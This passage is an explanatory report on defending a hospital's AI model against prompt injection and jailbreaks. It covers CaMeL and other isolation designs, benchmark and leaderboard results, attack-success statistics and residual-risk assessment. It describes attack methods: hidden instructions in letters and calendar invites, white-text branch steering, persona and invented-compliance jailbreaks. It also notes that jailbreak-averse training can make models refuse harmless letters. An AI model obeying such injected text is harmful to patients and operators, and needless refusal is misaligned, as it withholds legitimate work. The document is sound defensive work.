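In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something like a surname. Programmers can stop this by sending commands and data separately. In his December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that prompt injection probably has no similar cure, though many security engineers expect one.

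He bases his argument on the lack of any such separation between instructions and data inside a language model. Developers can train a model to favour instructions, mark outside text as data or search for suspicious phrases, but in his view all these methods try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. Developers may therefore never fully mitigate prompt injection. He is especially wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can keep rephrasing.

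David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software. With a language model, he thinks they should assume that the trick will sometimes work and that the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. A hospital that gives a model a tool for sending letters should ask what would happen if a stranger could send letters in the hospital's name. If it can't tolerate the remaining risk after limiting the damage, he writes, the task may not suit a language model.

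He also worries that companies are adding language models to most of their software much as they once built unprotected databases into a great many websites. SQL injection attacks on those databases peaked around 2010, and companies improved their security habits only after a decade of break-ins.

The argument is convincing about current models, but it doesn't show that every product built on a model must stay open to attack, and David C doesn't claim that it does. He recommends rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model. One rule, which came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An assistant would then have no access to the hospital's tools while reading a stranger's email, because the stranger has none.

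### Designs that limit what injected text can cause

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, also doubt that general-purpose agents built on today's models can be reliably safe. They propose limiting what agents can do so that, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a harmful action, and they describe six ways to design such agents.

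| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Little through outside text, though the model may pick the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything from outside | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
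| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Corrupt the text that the reading model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text | Corrupt the data that passes through the program |
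| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step that came before the deletion |

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual-model design with a written program. Suppose the nurse asks the assistant to summarise a referral letter and send the summary to the patient's family doctor. A planning model sees her request but not the letter. It writes a short program to fetch the letter, have a second model summarise it, look up the doctor's address in the hospital's register and send the summary. The second model reads the letter but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks which values came from the letter. The hospital can also set policies, such as a ban on sending patient data to any address that came from the letter.

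If the letter contains a hidden order to send the patient's file to an outsider, the file isn't sent, because the program has no such step and the letter can't add one. This holds even if the second model treats the order as genuine.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how this protection affects task completion when several agents work together. They gave 112 industrial maintenance tasks to teams of agents running on five models. Adding CaMeL to every agent cut the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look somewhere else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it.

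In a separate test with injected instructions, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable. Adding CaMeL to a strong model would thus make the assistant clearly less useful while barely reducing successful attacks in this test. But the attacks were not tailored to each model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against interpreting GPT-5.5's perfect score as immunity.

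*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports more favourably that the original, single-agent version of CaMeL stops nearly all injections on the AgentDojo tasks with "comparable task performance". Both accounts can be right, and a hospital would have to test the design on its own tasks to learn which is closer to its case.

CaMeL doesn't check whether the letter is accurate, so a false dose in it can end up in the summary that the program sends to the right doctor. It also treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't protect against a jailbreak by the nurse herself.

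Outside text can also influence which of the program's existing steps run. If the program moves a patient up the queue whenever a letter describes the case as urgent, a patient can still jump the queue by adding white text to his letter that calls his case urgent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They cite other researchers' finding that CaMeL's software can fail to track this influence and treat a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it.

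Agents that are safe individually can also be unsafe together. In one experiment, a coordinating agent worked with one agent that read a database and another that sent messages, and all three ran CaMeL. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The user asked the coordinator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie. The coordinator did not follow the planted instruction, but it pasted the summary, which contained that instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted order, so it wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the outside address.

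The researchers fixed this by giving agents one channel for instructions and another for data. None of the attacks in their test then succeeded, but completion of maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average. A hospital that buys a records assistant from one company and a messaging assistant from another would need both assistants to use the same two channels.

Some work doesn't fit these designs. For example, if a nurse tells the assistant to do whatever the referring doctor requests in a letter, the letter's contents have to determine the assistant's actions, which CaMeL prevents.

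Zhou and colleagues describe a defense against planted guidelines called RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, so that a limited number of false passages provably can't change the result. This works if the hospital has several independent documents on a question, but on many questions it will have only one.

### Approval and monitoring

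The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises requiring a person's approval before an assistant sends external email, deletes data, changes permissions or spends money. The hospital can introduce this on its own, and it works against attacks that no one foresaw, but only if the result looks odd to someone who knows the work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers can approve unsafe actions, and the studies of doctors who followed wrong advice support this concern. A hospital will probably get better checking if it requires approval only for a few serious actions rather than for every action.

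David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it succeeds, so a run of failed tool calls in the logs can reveal them early. To investigate afterwards, the hospital needs a record of the model's full input and output and of every tool call. These logs create another large collection of patients' messages that the hospital must protect.

Serious attacks may be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a provider that checks each conversation separately and deletes it immediately will miss some of them. Starting with Fable 5, Anthropic therefore began keeping customers' data for 30 days, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model on those terms.

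In September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software searches it for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen logins or attempts to develop cyberattacks. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the cloud company bills for the storage. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

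Unlike a large bank, a small hospital may not have staff who can follow up such warnings at night, and weekend warnings won't protect anyone in time if nobody reads them until Monday. The listed signs also don't include a wrong dose or a missing symptom, so the hospital would have to check for those itself.

### Who can install what

Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, customers can install 20 without the provider's help. The other 30 need changes to the model or to the servers it runs on. Seven of the 20 are checks around the model, such as filters and ways of marking outside text. Four are designs that isolate untrusted content, including CaMeL. Five remove or disguise sensitive words before the customer sends a prompt, and two protect private examples in prompts. The last two are Jatmo and the statistical test that auditors used on the Llama services.

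"Customer" here means whoever builds on the provider's model. A hospital that buys a finished scribe is a customer of the scribe's developer and can't rebuild the product around CaMeL. For such a hospital the number is well below 20, and its main influence is through what it demands before signing the contract.

Customers are least able to protect themselves from the provider. Ten of the defences use cryptography or special hardware to guard against a provider that might read customers' data or run the wrong model, but customers can't install any of them on their own. Some are also far too slow for practical use. PUMA, a cryptographic method that hides the prompt from the provider, took about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model, so a 100-token reply would take more than eight hours.

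Hardware protection is much more practical. Some Nvidia processors can shield a computation from the machine's owner while slowing most requests by less than 7%. The main obstacle is that a hospital can only ask the provider to switch the protection on and let customers verify it.

A hospital can always send the provider less information. Software on the hospital's own computers can replace names and addresses before a message is sent. Zhou and colleagues note that such methods protect explicit identifiers better than the meaning of a request. The software would remove "Maria Keller" from a message but might leave "the mayor's wife, who is HIV-positive".

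### Why layers don't multiply

Anthropic says that each of Fable's safeguards is imperfect but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. How well any set of safeguards works together depends on whether they fail on the same inputs.

Suppose a hospital has three filters in a row, each of which misses 10% of malicious messages. If their misses were unrelated, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of these messages would pass all three. If instead half of each filter's misses are the same messages, the 5% that read just like ordinary letters, then at least 5% get through, which is 50 times as many. A fourth filter of the same kind would hardly help. An attacker who discovers which messages pass will send only those.

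Safeguards that rely on a language model's judgement may all fail on the same request. The model that answers, the classifier that screens its input and the second model that reviews the draft may have learned from similar text, so wording that makes a request seem innocent to one can also mislead the others. Zhou and colleagues cite researchers who designed attacks specifically against 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks got past all 12 and worked more than 90% of the time against most of them.

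Layered safeguards protect more when an attacker needs something different to get past each one. For example, a stranger who poses as a patient to steal someone else's file may get past every filter with clever wording. But if the application retrieves only the sender's own records, wording alone won't get him the file, and he must also steal a patient's login. Quite different safeguards can still all be bypassed, as EchoLeak showed. Its designers found a separate exception to each of several, though this took skilled people and several distinct flaws.

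The assistant's failure to mention dizziness in its draft would get past nearly all of these layers, because the draft contains nothing to refuse, filter or block. Only the nurse could catch the omission, by reading the patient's own message. The hospital could help her with a few lines of ordinary code that search each message for a list of warning symptoms and display any matches beside the draft. The code would find the word "dizzy" but miss descriptions in other words, such as "the room keeps tilting".

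## Measuring how well an assistant resists attack

Suppose the hospital invents 200 patient messages, each mentioning a symptom that needs a doctor that day. When it sends them to its assistant, 196 of the drafts point out the symptom. The hospital's testers then hide an instruction in every message telling the assistant to leave symptoms out, and only 170 drafts point it out. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that produce the prohibited output or action, in this case the omission:

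ASR = bad responses under attack ÷ all responses under attack = 30 ÷ 200 = 15%

The assistant also left out four symptoms when nobody was attacking it, so the hidden instruction probably doesn't explain all 30 omissions. The resilience gap takes account of this. Researchers devised it for jailbreaks, but the same subtraction works for injections:

Resilience gap = safe rate without the attack − safe rate under attack = 98% − 85% = 13 percentage points

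The gap between error rates with and without an attack measures only the errors the attacker adds, but errors the assistant makes without an attack also harm patients. An assistant that left the symptom out of half its drafts, attacked or not, would have a gap of zero and still be dangerous.

An attack success rate (ASR) means little unless the reader knows what the testers counted. Some studies count every answer that isn't an explicit refusal as a success, while others require the answer to fulfil the harmful request. The unit of measurement, such as agents or chats, matters just as much. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes a public competition in which attackers broke all 50 of the AI agents they faced, an ASR of 100% per agent. They produced about one violation in every 25 chats, an ASR of about 4% per chat.

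### Eight open models and eleven known jailbreaks

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Benchmark in October 2026. Maple and colleagues took 264 plainly harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and breaches of privacy. They sent each request to eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, first as written and then rewritten using known jailbreaks. The results cover 11 jailbreaks, because the automated judge could not properly assess a twelfth.

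The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero.

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, even had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. The models may have detected the jailbreaks and refused, they may have failed to interpret a disguised request, or the judge may have failed to interpret a disguised answer. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which. They also point out that a developer can train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request is harmless. That would improve the model's score, but a hospital's assistant might then refuse a referral letter because of its unusual format.

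The models were best at refusing plain requests about violent crime, where only three of 192 responses (1.56%) were unsafe. Jailbreaks raised that rate to 16.67%. For self-harm, they raised it only from 14.06% to 16.05%. A provider's report of near-perfect refusals of plain requests is therefore weak evidence that its model will refuse disguised ones.

Role-play and similar templates worked best, with an average ASR of 35.7%, followed by requests wrapped in structured formats at 32.8%. Codes, altered spellings and direct orders to ignore the rules had ASRs between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the rate for plain requests. Some models may have been unable to read the codes. If so, a more capable model could be more vulnerable to them until its safety training covered them.

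All these figures depend on language models that judged whether each response was unsafe. Maple and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human labels and found that the judges missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The team accepted many false alarms to miss fewer unsafe responses.

Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, however. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe responses would rate that share of a perfectly safe model's responses as unsafe, yet the benchmark's rate under attack was 18.65%. The 859 responses in the comparison came from only 15 requests and may have been unusually hard to judge. Applying the published error rates therefore can't correct the published results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

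The 11.08% baseline also calls for caution because it doesn't estimate how often a model gives unsafe answers in ordinary use. The team kept only requests that had produced unsafe responses from at least two of 12 models in a preliminary test, and then favoured those that most models had handled safely. This is a sensible way to find requests on which a jailbreak could make a difference.

The benchmark also omits much of what a hospital would want to know. It tests models without tools on single text messages, so it doesn't cover longer conversations or tool use. It includes no closed models, partly because providers' terms may forbid such attacks.

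Conley and Chang (2026), two researchers at Cisco, tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks that ran over several turns. The two tests ranked the models differently. A hospital that chose the top model in the single-prompt test to chat with patients might not get the one that best resists an attacker who persists over several turns.

The benchmark also leaves out medical advice. Its standard accepts detailed medical, legal and financial advice if the model adds a disclaimer that it isn't a professional. Maple and colleagues saw little point in testing whether a jailbreak could remove the disclaimer, since anyone using a jailbreak is already ignoring such warnings. That makes sense for their purpose, but a model could earn an excellent grade on this benchmark and still give harmful medical advice, such as to double a patient's dose.

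### Searching for universal jailbreaks

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested closed models for universal jailbreaks in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, even if it failed in the other four domains or on other models.

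The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. Examples include setting up a persona and inventing earlier messages in which the model complied. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so the team tested a sample. A computer chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose 500 more.

Each combination was first tested on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half of a domain's requests were tested on 24 new ones, and those that passed this second round were then tested on the domain's full set of 72.

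| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among the expert's 500 | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert mostly reused a few techniques that tend to work, so the 448 jailbreaks reflect fewer than 448 separate flaws, and one repair might stop many of them.

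The $58 is a simple average. The team also estimated the cost for an attacker who quickly screens each combination and then tests the promising ones on about 100 requests, adjusting for near-duplicates. A universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 would cost between $102 for chemical threats and $206 for cyberattacks by that method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for cyberattacks, which is presumably another simple average. All these amounts assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are useful for comparing models but are not what a criminal would pay.

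The true number of universal jailbreaks may be higher. Timm and colleagues also used language models as judges. Compared with human labels, the judges wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of successful jailbreak responses. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and not count as universal.

The problem was worst in biology, where the judges missed a third of the successful responses. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%. The miss rate must vary between jailbreaks, because the same kind of test found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. It found none for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but because the judges miss some successful responses, this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

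### When a fixed search finds nothing

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that these models resist common jailbreaks much better than the other two, but they can't rule out a universal jailbreak. The team tried 1,500 of more than 100 million combinations of techniques it already knew. It left out methods that revise an attack after seeing why it failed, because they cost much more to run, though it notes that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. FAR.AI says in its announcement that the result is not a "certificate of safety".

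Results for earlier models show that a fixed test can miss major weaknesses. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on how well they resist two collections of fixed jailbreaks and an adaptive attack called PAIR, in which a program keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the target's answers. On one of the fixed collections, Claude 4.5 scored 99.52 and Grok 4.1 scored 99.10, so a buyer would have had no reason to prefer either. Against PAIR, Claude scored 96 and Grok scored 38. Gemini 3 scored about 95 on the same fixed collection but 20 against PAIR.

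An organisation choosing between models can still use a fixed test to rule some out. If known jailbreaks broke a model for $58, a persistent attacker is unlikely to find it harder to break. A model that passes needs further testing by people or programs that can learn from their failed attacks.

### Prompt injection within 15 attacks

A model that resists jailbreaks doesn't necessarily resist prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers both, in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. Anthropic's models did slightly worse. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result, at 94.3%, although Gray Swan had developed 12 new tests with Nvidia. Fakti.bg's *Some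 AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones on the tracker. But in *aiXamine*'s jailbreak tests, the open-weight Qwen3.5 models beat every closed model. The two tests covered different models and different kinds of attack, so the results don't contradict each other.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% figure as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. This probably means the chance that at least one of the 15 works, which would be about 0.16% per attack if the attacks were independent. If 2.3% were instead the average for a single attack, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attacks worked would be about 29%. A buyer who compares this figure with another company's single-attempt score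 could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

Providers' own figures are no easier to compare, and a safer product may have a worse score because its provider tested it harder. VentureBeat contrasts what four providers published. Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 on four kinds of task, some of them after one, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks against connections to other services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta tested agents on the 97 AgentDojo tasks.

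Competitions with human attackers give a better idea of what skilled people can do. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and also hide it from the user, as the EchoLeak email tried to do. Only about 3% of the attacks succeeded (more than 8,000), but every model failed at least once.

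NIST, the US standards institute, reports from its work with Gray Swan that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. A hospital that chooses a cheaper, weaker model may therefore be vulnerable to attacks developed against more robust ones.

### How small chances add up

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

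1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each malicious email has a *p* = 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can send 1,000 emails in a few minutes, so an attack success rate of 0.1% is reassuring only if something limits the number of attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. The formula predicts about 38% for 10 attempts, which is fairly close, but more than 99% for 100.

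One likely reason is that some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose half of the hospital assistant's tasks are immune to an attack, while each attempt on the other half has a 0.2% chance of success. The average ASR is still 0.1%. But if an attacker picks a task at random and makes 1,000 attempts on it, the chance of at least one success is about 43%, compared with 63% if all tasks were equally vulnerable. If the attacker knows which tasks are vulnerable and picks one of those, the chance is about 86%. The hospital can't tell from the average ASR which of these three situations it is in.

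Safeguards slow the rise in attack success rate (ASR) over repeated attempts but don't stop it. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, which describes a model's tests. In one test, the ASR without additional safeguards was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With additional safeguards, it was still 57.1% by the 200th. The results cover one kind of task on a model that Anthropic has since replaced, but a hospital should still ask a provider for results at several numbers of attempts.

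### The rule of three

Suppose that the hospital tries 300 malicious letters and none succeeds. The chance of success could still be above zero. To find out how high it could plausibly be, one can look for the value of *p* at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

If no attack succeeds in a large number *n* of independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of success is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For example, 300 tests without a success give an upper bound of about 1%.

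If each attack attempt had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The hospital's 300 clean tests therefore don't rule out a serious weakness. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 tests with no successful attacks.

Willison (2026) describes an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. He takes this as a sign that providers' training has made prompt injection much harder, which matches his own experience. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 0.05%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in another 1,000 attempts. Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

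FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 comes from the same rule. None of 1,000 random combinations was a universal jailbreak, so the upper bound on the share of universal jailbreaks among all combinations is about 0.3%. An attacker trying combinations at random would need more than 300 on average to find one, though a lucky attacker could find one on the first try for very little money.

### When attackers adapt

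Both calculations assume that later attempts resemble the earlier ones. An attacker who rewords each letter that fails breaks this assumption, because his hundredth letter may have a much better chance than his first. Once a letter works, he can send it again, and it may keep working nearly every time until someone notices.

The rule of three doesn't cover this, because it applies only to the kind of letter the hospital tested. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter warns that attackers now use long passages resembling computer code, which models treat as genuine instructions. If none of the hospital's 300 letters looked like that, the 1% bound doesn't apply to such an attack. The bound is also invalid if the testers wrote one letter and changed a few words 299 times. All 300 attacks might then have failed for the same reason, and the hospital would have learned little more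 than it would from one test.

Testers should report how much skill, time and knowledge of the system went into their attacks. "Two experienced testers with a week and full knowledge of the system prompt could not extract a record" is more useful than "0 of 300 attacks succeeded", because it describes the kind of attacker the assistant withstood. A hospital can then judge whether the attackers it worries about are more skilled or would spend longer trying.

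### What the operator has to test itself

The best models on Gray Swan's tracker rarely fell to injections, but in *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), all eight leading models tested failed in more than half of 147 malicious scenarios. The models acted as agents doing office work, and the scenarios came from seven industries. Cohen and Segal's company, Alice, works in AI safety and may gain from alarming results, and the two tests probably didn't cover the same models. Still, the contrast suggests that a model's score depends heavily on the work testers give it.

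The hospital's assistant has its own system prompt, documents, tools and filters, so it could be safer or less safe than the model's score suggests. A model that often obeys instructions to email records to strangers can't send them if the application has no email tool. A much more resistant model could still queue the wrong drug if its system prompt told it to carry out any request from a referring doctor.

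A model's resistance to attack also depends on its settings. Timm and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning levels, and higher levels generally make models harder to jailbreak. A hospital that chose a lower level to get faster drafts would be using a configuration they did not test.

The hospital therefore has to test the complete assistant. It can use a copy with the same settings as the real one and invented patient records. It should first get the provider's written permission, since some terms of service forbid attacks even by paying customers.

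| Where the test text goes | What the tester tries to do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's message | Obtain another patient's details | The draft contains anything from another record |
| A referral letter | Change a prescription | The queue contains a drug or dose that is not on the repeat list |
| A document in the knowledge base | Plant a false dosing rule | The draft repeats the false dose |
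| The nurse's request | Obtain a diagnosis that the system prompt forbids | The draft contains a diagnosis |
| A toxicologist's genuine question | Get a useful answer | The assistant refuses |

The hospital can check most outcomes with ordinary code, whereas the researchers at MLCommons and FAR.AI needed language models to judge thousands of free-form answers. Code can detect a wrong dose in the queue or another patient's name in a draft. A person needs to judge only a few outcomes, such as a badly worded warning about a symptom.

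Testers should send each message both with and without the attack, as when measuring the resilience gap, and repeat both versions several times because outputs vary. Otherwise they may blame an attack for something the assistant often does without one.

Testers should also record how far each attack gets. Suppose that 40 of 400 malicious letters cause the model to request a wrong prescription. The application's code blocks 36 of these requests, and the clinician rejects three of the remaining four. The model's attack success rate is 10%, but the rate for the whole system is one in 400, or 0.25%. The hospital needs both numbers because the clinician may face all 40 wrong requests if the developer later loosens the code's rules.

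The clinician's part is the hardest to test fairly. A clinician who knows that half of the prescriptions were planted to test her will read them more carefully than she would read the sixtieth on a busy afternoon. The hospital could mix a few invented cases into her ordinary queue, provided that software stops them before they reach the pharmacy. It should tell her that it runs such tests, but not when they will happen.

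These results soon go out of date. When Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3, the ten universal biology jailbreaks disappeared, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall. A provider could correctly describe that update as better protection against biology jailbreaks, while a customer worried about cyberattacks gained nothing. The hospital should repeat its tests whenever the provider changes the model or the developer adds a tool. It can rerun the old attacks automatically in an hour, but it also needs someone to invent new ones.

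A small hospital can't do all of this testing. If the assistant's developer serves 40 hospitals with the same product, it could pay skilled attackers to test the product once and share the results with every hospital. Each hospital would then only have to test what differs locally, mainly its documents, permissions and the way staff handle the drafts.

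## Estimating residual risk before deployment

Tests measure how often a hospital's assistant fails under attack. Before patients start using the assistant, the hospital also has to estimate how much harm those failures would do in practice.

### What counts as residual risk

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment". Treatment covers anything an organisation does to modify a risk, such as removing its source, making it less likely, limiting the consequences, buying insurance or giving up the activity. India adopted the text unchanged from ISO's *Risk management* (2022), an international standard that defines general terms for risk.

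NIST's glossary entry for *residual risk* lists three definitions from NIST's own and related publications. Two define it as the risk left after security measures or controls. Under the other, only responses that an organisation has "documented and performed" count, so a filter that the hospital has bought but not switched on would not reduce its residual risk.

The estimate starts from inherent risk, which NIST's *Inherent Risk* defines as the risk "in the absence of any direct or focused actions by management". For a hosted assistant, that starting point isn't obvious, because the hospital can't obtain the model without the provider's refusal training. The simplest solution is to count the provider's safeguards as part of the starting point and the hospital's own measures as treatment. The hospital's inherent risk can then change suddenly when the provider updates the model.

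Under the ISO vocabulary, residual risk also includes risks that nobody has identified. Before 2025, few Copilot customers would have listed an image address as a way for their data to leave the company, but it was still part of their residual risk. An estimate covers only the hazards people thought of, so it can be too low even if every number in it is right.

Accepted risk differs from residual risk, which is an amount, because the ISO vocabulary describes acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". A hospital can have a large residual risk that nobody has accepted because nobody has looked at it. It can also accept a small risk without treating it. The vocabulary also calls residual risk "retained risk", which is slightly confusing because retaining something sounds like a choice.

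Residual risk can be higher than inherent risk minus the reduction expected from safeguards. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, controls "do not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect" and treatment can create new risks. Logs of patients' messages, for example, are a safeguard that creates a new risk.

### The steps of an assessment

The hospital starts by writing down what the assistant will and won't do. For example, the assistant might draft replies to adult patients and queue repeat prescriptions, but not sort messages by urgency. The description should also cover the model version, the settings, the expected number of messages and the staff who check the output. A limit is only useful if something enforces it. If nurses can paste in a child's message, the hospital should count children as part of the use, even if the description excludes them.

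The assessors then list hazards and attackers, preferably starting with injuries and losses instead of types of attack, because accidents can cause the same harm. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* counts human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as threat sources, as well as hostile attacks. It describes attackers by what they want, what they can do and whom they target. Natanzi and Tang distinguish between a user who sends a few prompts, a user who sends many and learns from the answers, and an outsider who controls only a document. One person can fill several of these roles, for example by probing the assistant as a user and then planting a web page for it to find.

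NIST recommends describing whole scenarios, because some weaknesses matter only after an attacker has exploited another. In one possible scenario for the hospital, someone sends a message in a patient's name with an instruction hidden in it. The assistant queues a drug that the patient has stopped taking but that is still on her repeat list, the clinician approves it, and the pharmacy hands it over. Lists of threats also reflect what the people writing them have recently read. A team that has just studied EchoLeak may think of five ways to steal data and forget the dizzy patient. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST guidance, has a section on reducing this bias.

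Next, the team rates how likely and how severe each hazard would be without the hospital's safeguards. NIST splits likelihood into the chance that someone starts an attack within a stated period and the chance that the attack, once started, does harm. For accidents, the team can estimate likelihood from past records. The hospital will never run the assistant unprotected, but these first ratings show how much depends on each safeguard. For example, if only a clinician's approval keeps a hazard from being both likely and deadly, the hospital is exposed to that hazard whenever she is too busy to check.

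The team then assigns safeguards to hazards and notes whether each safeguard lowers the likelihood or the severity. This makes gaps easy to see, including hazards with no safeguard. Next, the team tests the complete assistant to replace some of the assumptions with measurements.

The team rates every hazard again on the same scales, including any that the safeguards have created. It also has to consider how attackers will respond to the safeguards. They may wait, choose a less protected target, spend more or try another method, which NIST calls threat shifting. Blocking an attacker's previous method therefore doesn't remove all the risk from that attacker.

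Finally, the team records what it doesn't know. An invented record for the hospital might include these rows:

| Hazard | Before safeguards | Main safeguards | After safeguards | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forged message leads to a wrong prescription | Likely, severe | Limits on the tool, clinician's approval | Unlikely, severe | How many attackers will try |
| A draft omits an urgent symptom | Likely, severe | Symptom search, nurse reads the message | Possible, severe | How often the nurse reads only the draft |
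| A reply reveals another patient's details | Possible, serious | Retrieval limited to the sender's records | Rare, serious | Whether there is a route nobody tested |
| The assistant refuses an urgent toxicology question | Possible, severe | A telephone number for a poison centre | Possible, moderate | How refusals change after an update |

The record also needs a date. NIST points out that any assessment is valid only for a limited time, because threats, systems and organisations change.

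### Rating attacks on Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, applied a similar procedure to people who use Google's Gemini assistants for private tasks. They adapted it from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. In their attacks, they hid instructions in a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document. When the user asked about the day's events, Gemini read the instructions and could later open smart-home windows, start a video call or send private data to the attacker. They rated 14 such scenarios and experimented only on their own accounts.

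They rated the impact of each scenario in four areas and used the highest of the four ratings:

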